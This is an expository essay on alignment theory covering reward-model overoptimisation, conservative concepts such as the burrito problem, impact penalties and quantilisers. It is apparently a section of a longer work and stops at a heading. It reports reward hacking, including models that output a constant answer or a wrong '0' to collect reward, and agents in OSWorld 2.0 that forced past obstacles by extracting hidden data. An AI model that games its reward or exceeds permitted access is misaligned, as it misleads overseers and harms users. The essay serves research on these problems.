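Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from examples will work on new cases. Its most familiar guarantee concerns average accuracy. Suppose a learner chooses from *N* possible rules using *n* labelled examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on new cases is within

√(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

of its error rate on the examples. With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most about three percentage points.

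This result is strong for sorting birds, but it requires new cases to come from the same source as the examples. An AI that pursues a category creates new cases itself instead of drawing them from that source. Even when the cases do come from the same source, the average error can be low while the case that matters most is misclassified.

Another branch, online learning, drops the assumption about where cases come from. The learner classifies one case at a time and then finds out the correct answer. Suppose one of a million rules is right. For each case, the learner can choose the answer given by most of the rules it hasn't ruled out. Each time it is wrong, it can discard at least half of those rules, so it makes at most 19 mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the cases.

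The limit on the number of mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen. One of the 19 could occur in a pivotal decision, such as the first time an AI is able to rebuild a city or replace the people who supervise it. The learner would find out it was wrong only after acting. By then the mistake might be irreversible, and there might be nobody left to correct the learner.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. A typical guarantee allows the number of mistakes to grow like the square root of the number of decisions. Over a million decisions, this might mean 1,000 mistakes, or 0.1% of decisions. If each mistake carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

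Plaut and colleagues multiply together the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. They prove that in the worst case, even an agent that can consult a mentor either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They get a better result when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases to ask about, also with the aim of getting the important answers before they matter.

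### Measuring Goodhart's law

Researchers can study Goodhart's law with reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers train language models using a reward model's score, so this learned score serves as a goal.

#### The curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements, using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

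They used two methods. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores closely followed

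*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on details such as the size of the proxy.

Both curves rise and then fall. The formula for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β, so going twice the best distance would cancel the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. More training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

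Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. By the optimiser's curse, some of the answers with the highest proxy scores will owe them to luck. The expected true gain is then the proxy's gain multiplied by

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, makes the real gain smaller than the measured one, but a higher proxy score would still mean a better answer on average. The gold score eventually fell, so either the noise had a different form or the proxy had begun to fail in another way. For example, the proxy might have become misleading at extreme values, as the classifier did at *x* = 5.

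Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit GPT-4's judgments of these models' answers surprisingly well.

#### How much optimisation a given amount of data supports

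Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent true score drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the expected gain over the original model is at most

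σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm.

Extra data raises the limit very slowly. In the most favourable case, *p* = 1, the bound for 300,000 comparisons is about 5.2σ. Ten times as many raise it by only 8%, to about 5.6σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain across dataset sizes, compared with 57% for *M* itself. Log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, so this part of the test mainly shows that the benefits of data grow slowly. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise changed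 about a third of the labels.

Both studies used a reward model as the gold standard, so mistakes that the proxy shared with the gold model would not count as errors. Heavy optimisation could therefore do more harm than either study measured.

#### Rare but enormous errors

The average size of the errors may matter less than how quickly very large ones become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

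Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this may not help if the error in the score has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*². A model that moved a probability of 0.00001 onto answers with errors above a million would raise its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. In the heavy-tailed case, the model's score could rise without limit while its behaviour stayed almost exactly the same and the average true value of its answers did not improve.

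The result is far more favourable when the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails. The true value can then grow indefinitely as the penalty is relaxed, provided it has no upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate the independence condition. Their theorem about heavy tails shows only that bad solutions exist, not that training would find them.

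Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts that one of the models would score highly. A language model that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about the models tested, but heavy-tailed quantities are common, and future sources of reward might have them.

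A probability of membership can't exceed 1, so a category scored this way can't have heavy-tailed errors, but the other dangers remain. In the search through a billion candidates, all thousand false positives might have a probability close to 1, and the AI would still choose the one that was easiest to achieve.

### From scorers that people designed to clusters

In the reward-model experiments, more comparisons improved the proxy because each one carried some information about the gold standard. Unlabelled data carries no such information about the designers' intentions, so weighing another million birds would not make either cluster a better match for "hungry birds".

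Aouad and colleagues' bound is an extreme version of this point. With no comparisons, *M* = 0 and log(1) = 0, so the expected gain is zero no matter how much the AI optimises. The bound assumes that the true scores are independent of everything else the AI knows. Wentworth would reject this assumption because he thinks good learners often find the same things in the data that people care about. If he is right, an AI could gain something from clusters alone, and a few labels to choose between them could increase the gain far more than the bound suggests.

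#### Rewarding the largest group

Some experiments have used an unlabelled group directly as a goal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and grouped the answers by final result. They then rewarded the model for every answer in the largest group, without telling it which answers were correct.

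Rewarding the model when its answers agreed worked well at first. With two of the three sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained with correct answers. With the third set, accuracy improved for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At about the same time, the model's reward jumped, because it had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guaranteed that its answers would agree. The researchers could tell when to stop training by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, but this check relies on labels.

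*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar failure. A model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution. It correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave "0" as its final answer. It did the same for a problem about a spinning wheel, and received the full reward both times. The model could evidently still solve the problems, so its failure came from the goal, not from a lack of ability.

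More careful grouping may delay this. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) grouped answers by meaning and excluded questions on which the model's answers were too scattered or too uniform, partly to stop the model from settling on confident mistakes. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared many methods that draw rewards from a model's own confidence and found that all eventually collapsed, whatever the settings.

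*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a direction of change that many problems share, so making the answers to one problem more alike also affects the others. The collapse became worse with more training problems. Removing the shared direction did not fully stop it, because the instability in a full network moved to another shared pattern. This fits well with the results of Wilson and colleagues, who found that the errors of a majority vote were nearly unrelated from one problem to the next, which explains the early success. They expected the method to fail once errors became shared.

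These experiments are strong evidence that deriving a goal from grouping instead of human labels doesn't by itself make it safe. They are weaker evidence about clusters that stay fixed, because the model in these experiments produced the answers that formed the groups and so could create a larger group by changing its own behaviour. An AI can't enlarge a group this way if engineers fixed the categories, such as two species of bird, before it began to act. But even with fixed clusters, strange cases can get the highest scores, and an AI can tamper with the readings that determine those scores.

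#### Whether clusters reduce the information a designer must supply

Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble from any fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. Under their assumptions, a goal that is safe for a highly capable AI must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what the designer values. *D* grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and *p* is the greatest chance that a capable AI could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The bound divides by *p* because the outcome the designer picked may turn out to be impossible, so the goal must also rank a great many alternatives correctly.

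If *D* were 100 bits and *p* one in a billion, the goal would need 100 billion bits. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset of yes-or-no comparisons could supply at most 300,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with a modest amount of information, a suitably weakened AI can do better than no AI. This result resembles the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves and is why some proposals, such as quantilisers, limit the search.

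The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A good category should make that assumption false. A second version groups outcomes into clusters whose members all have the same value, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching a cluster instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes will probably be possible or impossible together.

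That is reasonable for narrow clusters but less so for broad ones. A garden can be full of healthy birds in many ways, and an AI prevented from bringing about one of them could usually bring about another. If it could reach the cluster nine times out of ten, the requirement in the example would fall from 100 billion bits to about 111. But the clusters would also have to be uniform in value, which is harder to achieve when they are broad. "Healthy birds" might include birds in tiny cages, and dividing the cluster to exclude them takes more information about what the designer wants.

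## Proposals that draw the boundary on the safe side

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* is part of a discussion of very capable AI systems that would only carry out a series of limited tasks for a user. If the user asks for a burrito, for example, the system needs to provide one that is good to eat, made without harming anybody. It doesn't need to know which burrito is best, let alone what the best possible future would look like.

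In a limited task, the AI's category can wrongly exclude most acceptable outcomes and still work as a goal. If it excludes 999 of every 1,000 acceptable burritos, the user still gets a burrito as long as the AI can make one of the others. An AI that aimed for the best possible future would have much less room for error, because a category that excluded 99.9% of good futures might exclude all the ones people would most want. A limited task also avoids many disputed questions, such as whether Terri Schiavo was alive.

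The request is still hard to state. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, discusses the same case in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, and a commenter there explains the difficulty. Acceptable burritos are a tiny, irregular part of all possible arrangements of atoms. Of the arrangements closer to a particular example than to any other, the vast majority would be toxic and some would contain self-replicating machines. The user would also like the AI to use ordinary kitchen robots instead of nanotechnology, but "don't use nanotechnology" is hard to define without examples. Copying a burrito atom by atom wouldn't help, because that would require nanotechnology too.

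Designers can narrow the category of things an AI is meant to make, where false positives do the most harm, and widen the category of things it has to avoid, where false negatives do the most harm.

### Conservative concepts

A conservative concept is a simple category that includes as few things as possible while still covering the known examples. Arbital illustrates this with someone who has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit these answers.

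| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule will choose "odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. The rule at the bottom of the table accepts nothing new, so an AI that used it could only make copies. A conservative learner should choose a rule between these two.

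One way to decide how far to go is to treat the examples as random draws from the category. A rule that accepts *N* numbers gives each draw a probability of 1/*N*, so the four examples favour the primes from 3 to 19 over the odd numbers in that range by a factor of (9/7)⁴, or about 2.7. That may not be enough to justify the more complicated rule. Twenty prime draws would favour it by a factor of about 150. Taylor considered this approach for burritos but thought it assumed too much about how people pick their examples. It would also favour unusually uniform burritos, because including them in the category barely lowers the probability of each example.

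#### The burrito problem

Arbital's burrito problem is to get an AI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose designers show the AI five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things is a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poisoned burritos. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still accept one containing ricin. If they also added a ricin example, the AI might accept a burrito containing radioactive iodine.

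A conservative concept would rely on the positive examples instead. All five burritos happen to be free of poison, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude burritos containing botulinum, ricin or poisons the designers have never heard of.

Staying close to five examples can rule out almost all ordinary burritos. Suppose the AI measures 20 unrelated properties and accepts a burrito only if every one falls within the range of the examples. An ordinary new burrito has a 2/3 chance of falling within the range on any one property, so the chance that the AI accepts it is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. With 1,000 examples, the chance rises to 96%. Because the task is limited, even the five-example version could be useful if the AI can control all 20 properties when it cooks. But neither version would exclude a poison that affected none of the 20 properties.

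In this example, human values influence which burritos the AI sees. People made the five burritos to eat, so they had already excluded poisonous ones. The choice of properties also matters because, by the ugly duckling theorem, "close to the examples" has no meaning unless some features are given more weight than others.

#### Why the boundary has to enclose causes

Two burritos can look identical when only one is poisonous, so the boundary has to enclose burritos themselves, not images of them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sketches how an AI might learn a goal about the world rather than its sensor readings. In the paper's example, an AI has to put a sandwich in a room that it observes through a camera and a scale. It could cheat by placing a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on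 the scale.

A picture of a sandwich would give the same readings as a real one, but only until the AI moved the camera. If the AI has to compress the state of the room into a few numbers that predict what it would observe after any action, the sandwich and the picture should get different numbers. The AI could then aim for the numbers that accompanied a real sandwich.

This could still fail if the AI connected itself to a simulated room, because nothing it did afterwards would reveal the difference. Taylor and colleagues suggest preventing the numbers from jumping. Just before entering the simulation, the AI could still have found that the real room was empty, so its numbers would be far from those for a sandwich and would have to stay far from them. They thought the idea was worth exploring but had not formalised it.

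#### Conservative plans

Designers could apply the same idea to the AI's methods. A conservative plan for making a burrito would be to buy ingredients and cook them, because that resembles how people usually do it. Arbital also describes a video game in which an AI has watched people walk across a room and has to move a box to the far end. The AI can fly, but a conservative plan would keep it on the ground.

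Conservative plans may prevent some disasters that a conservative concept would not prevent. If a loophole led an AI to turn everything within reach into pink cars, some steps, such as dismantling stars for material, would be unlike anything people had approved. The AI could avoid those steps or report them to its user.

Arbital doesn't claim that this makes an AI's goals good. An AI with the goal of producing smiles, using both a conservative concept and conservative plans, might still give people heroin, since heroin is an existing drug with a known effect. This would be terrible, though closer to what the designers wanted than filling a galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

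*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* presents a more formal design, developed with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, for an agent that tends to avoid unprecedented actions. The more pessimistic its designers make it, the more observations it needs before it starts to act. It is uncertain whether an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would also be useful.

#### Whether conservatism needs its own method

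Taylor and colleagues compared several ways to learn a conservative category of screwdrivers from 10,000 examples and 10,000 other objects. A classifier might give its highest score to an extremely small screwdriver. A system could instead try to make screwdrivers that nobody could distinguish from the examples, but it might be much better at noticing differences than at removing them, for instance if it didn't have the exact shade of paint. Another option is to compress the examples into their important features and match only those, but strange objects might also match on every feature the compression kept. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that conservative concepts were a natural kind, so different learners might draw a "conservative" category more or less narrowly.

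Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 discussion on Arbital that designers might not need to work on conservative concepts separately. If they had a process that could determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, they could reward the AI based on the results. An AI that could learn the category "definitely a burrito" would earn high rewards by making only definite burritos, so ordinary training should favour conservative behaviour. Without such a process, Christiano saw little hope that the AI would generalize from its examples as intended.

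This is a good argument if the process can recognise every poison, but doing so is most of the difficulty. In the same discussion, someone suggested that the AI could simply make whatever was most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky replied on Arbital with the case of an AI that had seen fresh burritos as positive examples and stale ones as negative. The object it rated most likely to be a burrito might then be far fresher than any real burrito, though it is unclear what that would mean physically. It would be an extreme case with a very high score, like the three-kilogram goose.

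### Learning from positive examples only

Taylor's own method uses no negative examples. The AI studies the exact atomic arrangement of each example burrito and learns a probability distribution *b* over possible burritos. In theory it could do this with a form of Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer could carry this out, but it lets Taylor separate the problem of learning *b* from the problem of using it safely.

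If the AI could make any burrito, it could draw one at random from *b*, and the result should be about as safe as another burrito from the same kitchen. But its equipment can probably make only some burritos, which Taylor calls the feasible set, *f*. Drawing from *b* and keeping only feasible burritos might be dangerous, because if the only feasible burritos contained hostile nanomachines, the AI would certainly make one, even if they were very improbable under *b*.

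Taylor measures this danger in bits of unnaturalness. If a random burrito from *b* is feasible with probability *P*, the restricted distribution has −log₂ *P* bits. That is 3 bits if one burrito in eight is feasible, and about 20 if one in a million is. For any other distribution *g*, the measure is the logarithm of the largest value of *g*(*x*)/*b*(*x*).

With *n* bits of unnaturalness, no burrito is more than 2ⁿ times as probable under *g* as under *b*. For any harm *c*(*x*) that is never negative, it follows that

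E_*g*[*c*] ≤ 2ⁿ E_*b*[*c*].

Suppose that one natural burrito in 100,000 makes somebody ill. At 3 bits, at most 8 in 100,000 of the AI's burritos would make somebody ill. At 20 bits, the limit for ordinary food poisoning is above 100%, so it is useless. But if only one natural burrito in 10¹⁵ were catastrophic, the AI's chance of making a catastrophic one would be at most about one in a billion, even at 20 bits. The guarantee is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to know what the harm is.

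#### Paralysis and side effects

The measure treats harmless and dangerous novelty alike. If a machine cut every piece of onion to exactly the same size, its burritos would be safe to eat but extremely unnatural, because human kitchens practically never produce such burritos. An AI with a strict limit on unnaturalness might be unable to make anything, and Taylor found no clear way to tell it which differences are safe.

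Side effects cause a different problem. Making even one burrito could change history through a long chain of small accidents. Suppose half of all natural burritos eventually do a million units of good and the other half do a million units of harm, while the burrito itself is worth 1 unit. The large effects cancel out on average, but one bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half that do good, leaving an average loss of nearly a million. The theorem still holds, because the expected harm has only doubled from 500,000 to a million, but side effects now far outweigh the burrito's value.

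An AI would have to predict these chains of accidents to exploit them. Taylor thought it might be possible to limit how far a computation of bounded size could predict them. A commenter suggested comparing the predicted future with and without each burrito. If the two futures differed greatly for only a few burritos, the AI should avoid those.

Repeated requests also weaken the guarantee. If the AI makes 100 burritos independently, each with one bit of unnaturalness, the whole batch can have 100 bits, and the limit on harm from the batch as a whole rises by a factor of about 10³⁰. Many burritos could reveal what is in the feasible set, which might encode a dangerous message. Taylor suggested also limiting the unnaturalness of the process that generates the burritos.

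#### The radioactive burrito

In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) describes how biased examples could make a dangerous burrito seem more natural than a safe one. He imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the food supply. All the example burritos contain the extra carbon-14, so the AI learns it as a feature of burritos. By the time the AI starts cooking, the radiation has faded and ordinary ingredients no longer match the examples.

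Some of the examples also contained scraps of tin foil, so the AI has learned that burritos may include a little metal. It could then fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon atoms until the proportion of carbon-14 is right. Letting the AI use nanomachines would therefore lower the measured unnaturalness of its feasible set.

Taylor replied that these burritos would surely be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed, but said that all normal burritos were ruled out completely and these were not. He added that perhaps he should have chosen a better example.

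Taylor's reply is a strong objection to the details of the story. Solomonoff induction never gives any burrito a probability of zero, so burritos with normal carbon would be improbable but not impossible, and they might well remain more probable than burritos full of machines. Armstrong's general point still holds, because the measure compares a burrito with the examples rather than with what people want. If the examples share an accidental feature, as the tank photographs shared their weather, an AI with unusual abilities may reproduce that feature better than an ordinary cook does.

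### Refusing to classify unfamiliar cases

An AI could instead keep an ordinary classifier but not rely on it for cases unlike its training data. *Conservative classifiers*, also by Taylor, derives a rule for when to refuse. It assumes that using the classifier costs at most 1 unit per training case on average, and that refusing always costs *k*. To minimise the worst possible expected cost, the AI should use the classifier on a case *x* with probability

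min{1, *d* · *p*_train(*x*) / *p*_test(*x*)}.

Here *p*_train is how common the case was in training, *p*_test is how likely the AI thinks the case is to come next, and *d* depends on *k*.

Suppose strange cases make up 0.1% of the training data but half of the cases in use. The classifier could incur a loss of 1,000 on every strange case and still have an average loss of only 1 in training. If refusing incurs a loss of 10, Taylor's rule uses the classifier on every ordinary case but on only about one in 1,000 strange cases.

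The rule depends on predicting future cases accurately, and it can reject too many of them. If each case includes a date, every new case is later than the training data, so the AI will reject almost everything. The analysis also doesn't cover situations where the AI's decisions affect which cases come next, which is a serious gap if the category is used as a goal.

Ordinary classifiers divide all possible inputs among the categories they were trained on, so a network trained only on cats and dogs must label a picture of static as one or the other. Turner's *Open-Category Classification* proposes to draw the boundary more directly, by adding a training penalty for the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known category, so that most of the space becomes "unknown". A separate penalty on complexity should stop the classifier from memorising its examples. If more examples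 of an unusual kind arrive, the training error from misclassifying them eventually outweighs the penalty for assigning more of the space to a known category, and the boundary expands.

The share is easy to calculate for a very simple classifier. For example, a classifier that accepts a grey pixel only if its brightness is above 230, on a scale from 0 to 255, accepts 25 of the 256 possible values, or about 10%. There are far too many possible photographs to count this way. Turner suggested estimating the share inside a compressed representation of the images, but the work would still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. He acknowledged that the full proposal might be intractable.

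The penalty addresses neural networks' tendency to be confident about inputs far from their training data. However, an accepted region with a small volume can still include unsafe inputs. Poisoned burritos could occupy a tiny part of it, and removing them would hardly change the penalty.

### Searching inside a narrow category

A narrow category may still not be narrow enough. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an AI whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can control will often push the others to extreme values. A conservative concept limits more variables, but the AI can still push any that remain to extremes. For example, if an AI is asked to make the cheapest acceptable burrito and its category ignores long-term health, it may choose an ingredient that is cheap, looks normal and causes disease ten years later.

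Arbital accepts this objection. If designers rely on conservatism to contain a very powerful search, their definition of "conservative" can't have any loopholes. Even a simple and narrow category could include dangerous members, and a search for the member that scores highest on some other measure might select one of them.

Arbital suggests treating a plan as unusual if it is the only conservative plan with some special property that the search was looking for. But any plan the AI chooses is special at least in having been chosen, so the test might reject everything. A narrow category therefore protects best when the AI isn't searching very hard. It is still useful, because many false positives, including tiny screwdrivers and molecular smiley-faces, are far from any example and would be easy to exclude.

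### Replacing "bad impact" with "any impact"

Designers can define what an AI should avoid more broadly than they need to. A broader category can take less information to specify, even though it contains more. Suppose a cancer drug might alter 1,000 substances in a patient's blood, and changes to 50 of them would matter to the patient. There are about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 substances from 1,000, so identifying the right ones could take about 282 bits. The instruction "Don't alter any of them" takes very few bits and covers all 50. It also doesn't require the AI to know why a person cares more about serotonin than about a thyroid hormone.

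The problem is that people ask AI systems to do things because they want something to change. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. It shouldn't tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but the family's lives should change a great deal. An earlier proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein would measure the AI's effect by comparing a summary of the world after it acts with the same summary if it does nothing. Under that measure, the AI might build the house and then keep the family out, since this would reduce its total effect.

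Taylor and colleagues suggested using cause and effect to separate the two kinds of change. The completed house leads to the family's new life but not to the damage to the neighbours' homes. This test would still be imperfect, because a badly designed house might later collapse, which would also be a consequence of the completed house.

#### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Turner and his co-workers measured impact by changes in what an agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Before each action, it compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after that action with how well it could after doing nothing. For an action *a* in situation *s*, the agent's reward is

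*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × the average of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|.

*R* is the reward for the task, *Q*ᵢ is the best total the agent could still get for auxiliary goal *i*, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has a single auxiliary goal, for which it could get 10 units after doing nothing. If it breaks a conveyor belt, it could get only 4. If it moves a crate that it can easily put back, it could get 9.9. If it takes control of the factory next door, it could get 30. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.6, 0.01 and 2. The method penalises gains as well as losses, so it discourages the robot from acquiring power.

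*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. An agent moves around a large grid of coloured cells that appear and disappear according to fixed rules. It earns points for creating grey cells in certain places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which the agent can disturb just by walking past. The green cells don't affect the agent's points, but the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent damaged them.

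Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. Earlier, smaller tests used random functions as auxiliary goals, but learning those in SafeLife would have taken far too long. The researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each observation to one number. They used that number as the reward for a single auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. For the last 3.9 million steps of its standard training, the agent learned the task with the penalty, whose weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

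The researchers compared it with an agent that learned from the task reward alone.

| Task | Points compared with the ordinary agent | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | More | 28% |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | Fewer | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

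These results are some of the best evidence that a quantity learned without human labels can be useful in a goal. The auxiliary reward had no obvious meaning, yet preserving the ability to pursue it often protected something the designers cared about. Turner and colleagues suspected that wrecking a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so that losing the ability to pursue even one arbitrary goal is some sign of damage.

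They also tested a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It reduced side effects more than their method did on two tasks, but its agents consistently earned fewer points. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. Penalizing every change was therefore too broad in a world that changes by itself. Measuring what the agent could still achieve worked better because it mostly ignored changes that were easy to reverse.

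The method worked worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the researchers. When they raised the final λ to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The penalty also didn't prevent damaging mistakes during training. The researchers tested the agents in the same environments used for training, so the main comparison doesn't show how well the agents would behave in new ones.

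In a later note on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner argued that rewards shape the circuits a network develops, and rejected the common idea that they "incentivize" behaviour. On this view, the penalty gave the agents careful habits, but not necessarily the goal of having low impact.

#### Later methods

Researchers have since changed both the penalty and how they set its size. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a similar comparison with doing nothing but penalises only negative changes. This should interfere less with useful work, but the penalty no longer discourages an agent from gaining power.

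In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the idea to AI agents built on language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker models than the agent, and penalised actions whose scores differed from those of a cautious default. The penalty grows after a harmful action and shrinks after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a target the user chooses. In their tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them.

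This makes the method more practical, but someone or something must recognise harm after each action, so the design again depends on human judgements. A limit on the long-run rate of harm also gives little protection if a single action could be catastrophic.

Side effects remain a problem for capable systems. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long computer tasks and checked some of those tasks for side effects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made meaningful progress but often caused harm. When they met an obstacle, they tended to force their way past it, for example by extracting hidden data from an application instead of using its normal interface. Both models had learned from vast amounts of human writing, so ignorance of what people mind probably doesn't fully explain the harm.

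#### The cost of forbidding too much

A broad prohibition can also miss harms if it measures the wrong kind of change. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. In SafeLife, destroying green cells apparently reduced what the agent could do. But an AI that poisoned a neighbour's birds might lose no abilities and so receive no penalty. Designers could add auxiliary goals that depend on the neighbour's options, but they would have to specify who the neighbours are and which of their options matter.

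A penalty large enough to prevent every serious harm may also prevent the agent from doing its task, as it did when the SafeLife agent stopped moving. Designers can exempt the effects they want, but specifying each exemption takes information. In the cancer drug example, suppose the treatment has to change 50 of the 1,000 substances to work. Listing those 50 could take about 282 bits, as much as listing the 50 that the patient cares about.

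A broad prohibition therefore saves information only when the intended effects are few or easy to describe. It suits a limited task such as making a burrito, which should use up some ingredients and feed one person. A cure for cancer should let millions of people live longer, which would affect their families, their work and everyone they meet. Listing which of those effects to allow could be as hard as defining "bad impact".

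## Proposals that limit the search or ask about unclear cases

A narrow category can still have dangerous members, and a broad prohibition may need a long list of exemptions. Designers could instead keep the category they have and change how the AI uses it, either by limiting how hard it searches for a high score or by having it ask people about cases that its training doesn't settle. Asking gives the AI information about what people want, while limiting the search only reduces the damage it can do without that information.

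### Quantilisers

One way to limit the search is to let the AI stop at the first plan that is good enough. This is safe only if the AI considers harmless plans before extreme ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine asking an AI for a plan with a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan a clever system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would easily meet that requirement.

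In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions. A base distribution defines how ordinary each action is, for which it might use the probability that a person in the same position would take it. A 0.01-quantiliser ranks actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, keeps the top 1% as measured by base probability, and draws one of them at random. A *q*-quantiliser imitates the base behaviour when *q* = 1 and, as *q* approaches 0, turns into an agent that always takes the best action the base distribution allows.

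*New paper* (2015), an announcement of this work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer. If its goal is badly specified, a plan that causes more deaths from another disease might get a high score. A quantiliser would be unlikely to choose such a plan if hardly any ordinary plans for curing cancer involved causing those deaths.

#### Why the expected cost has a limit

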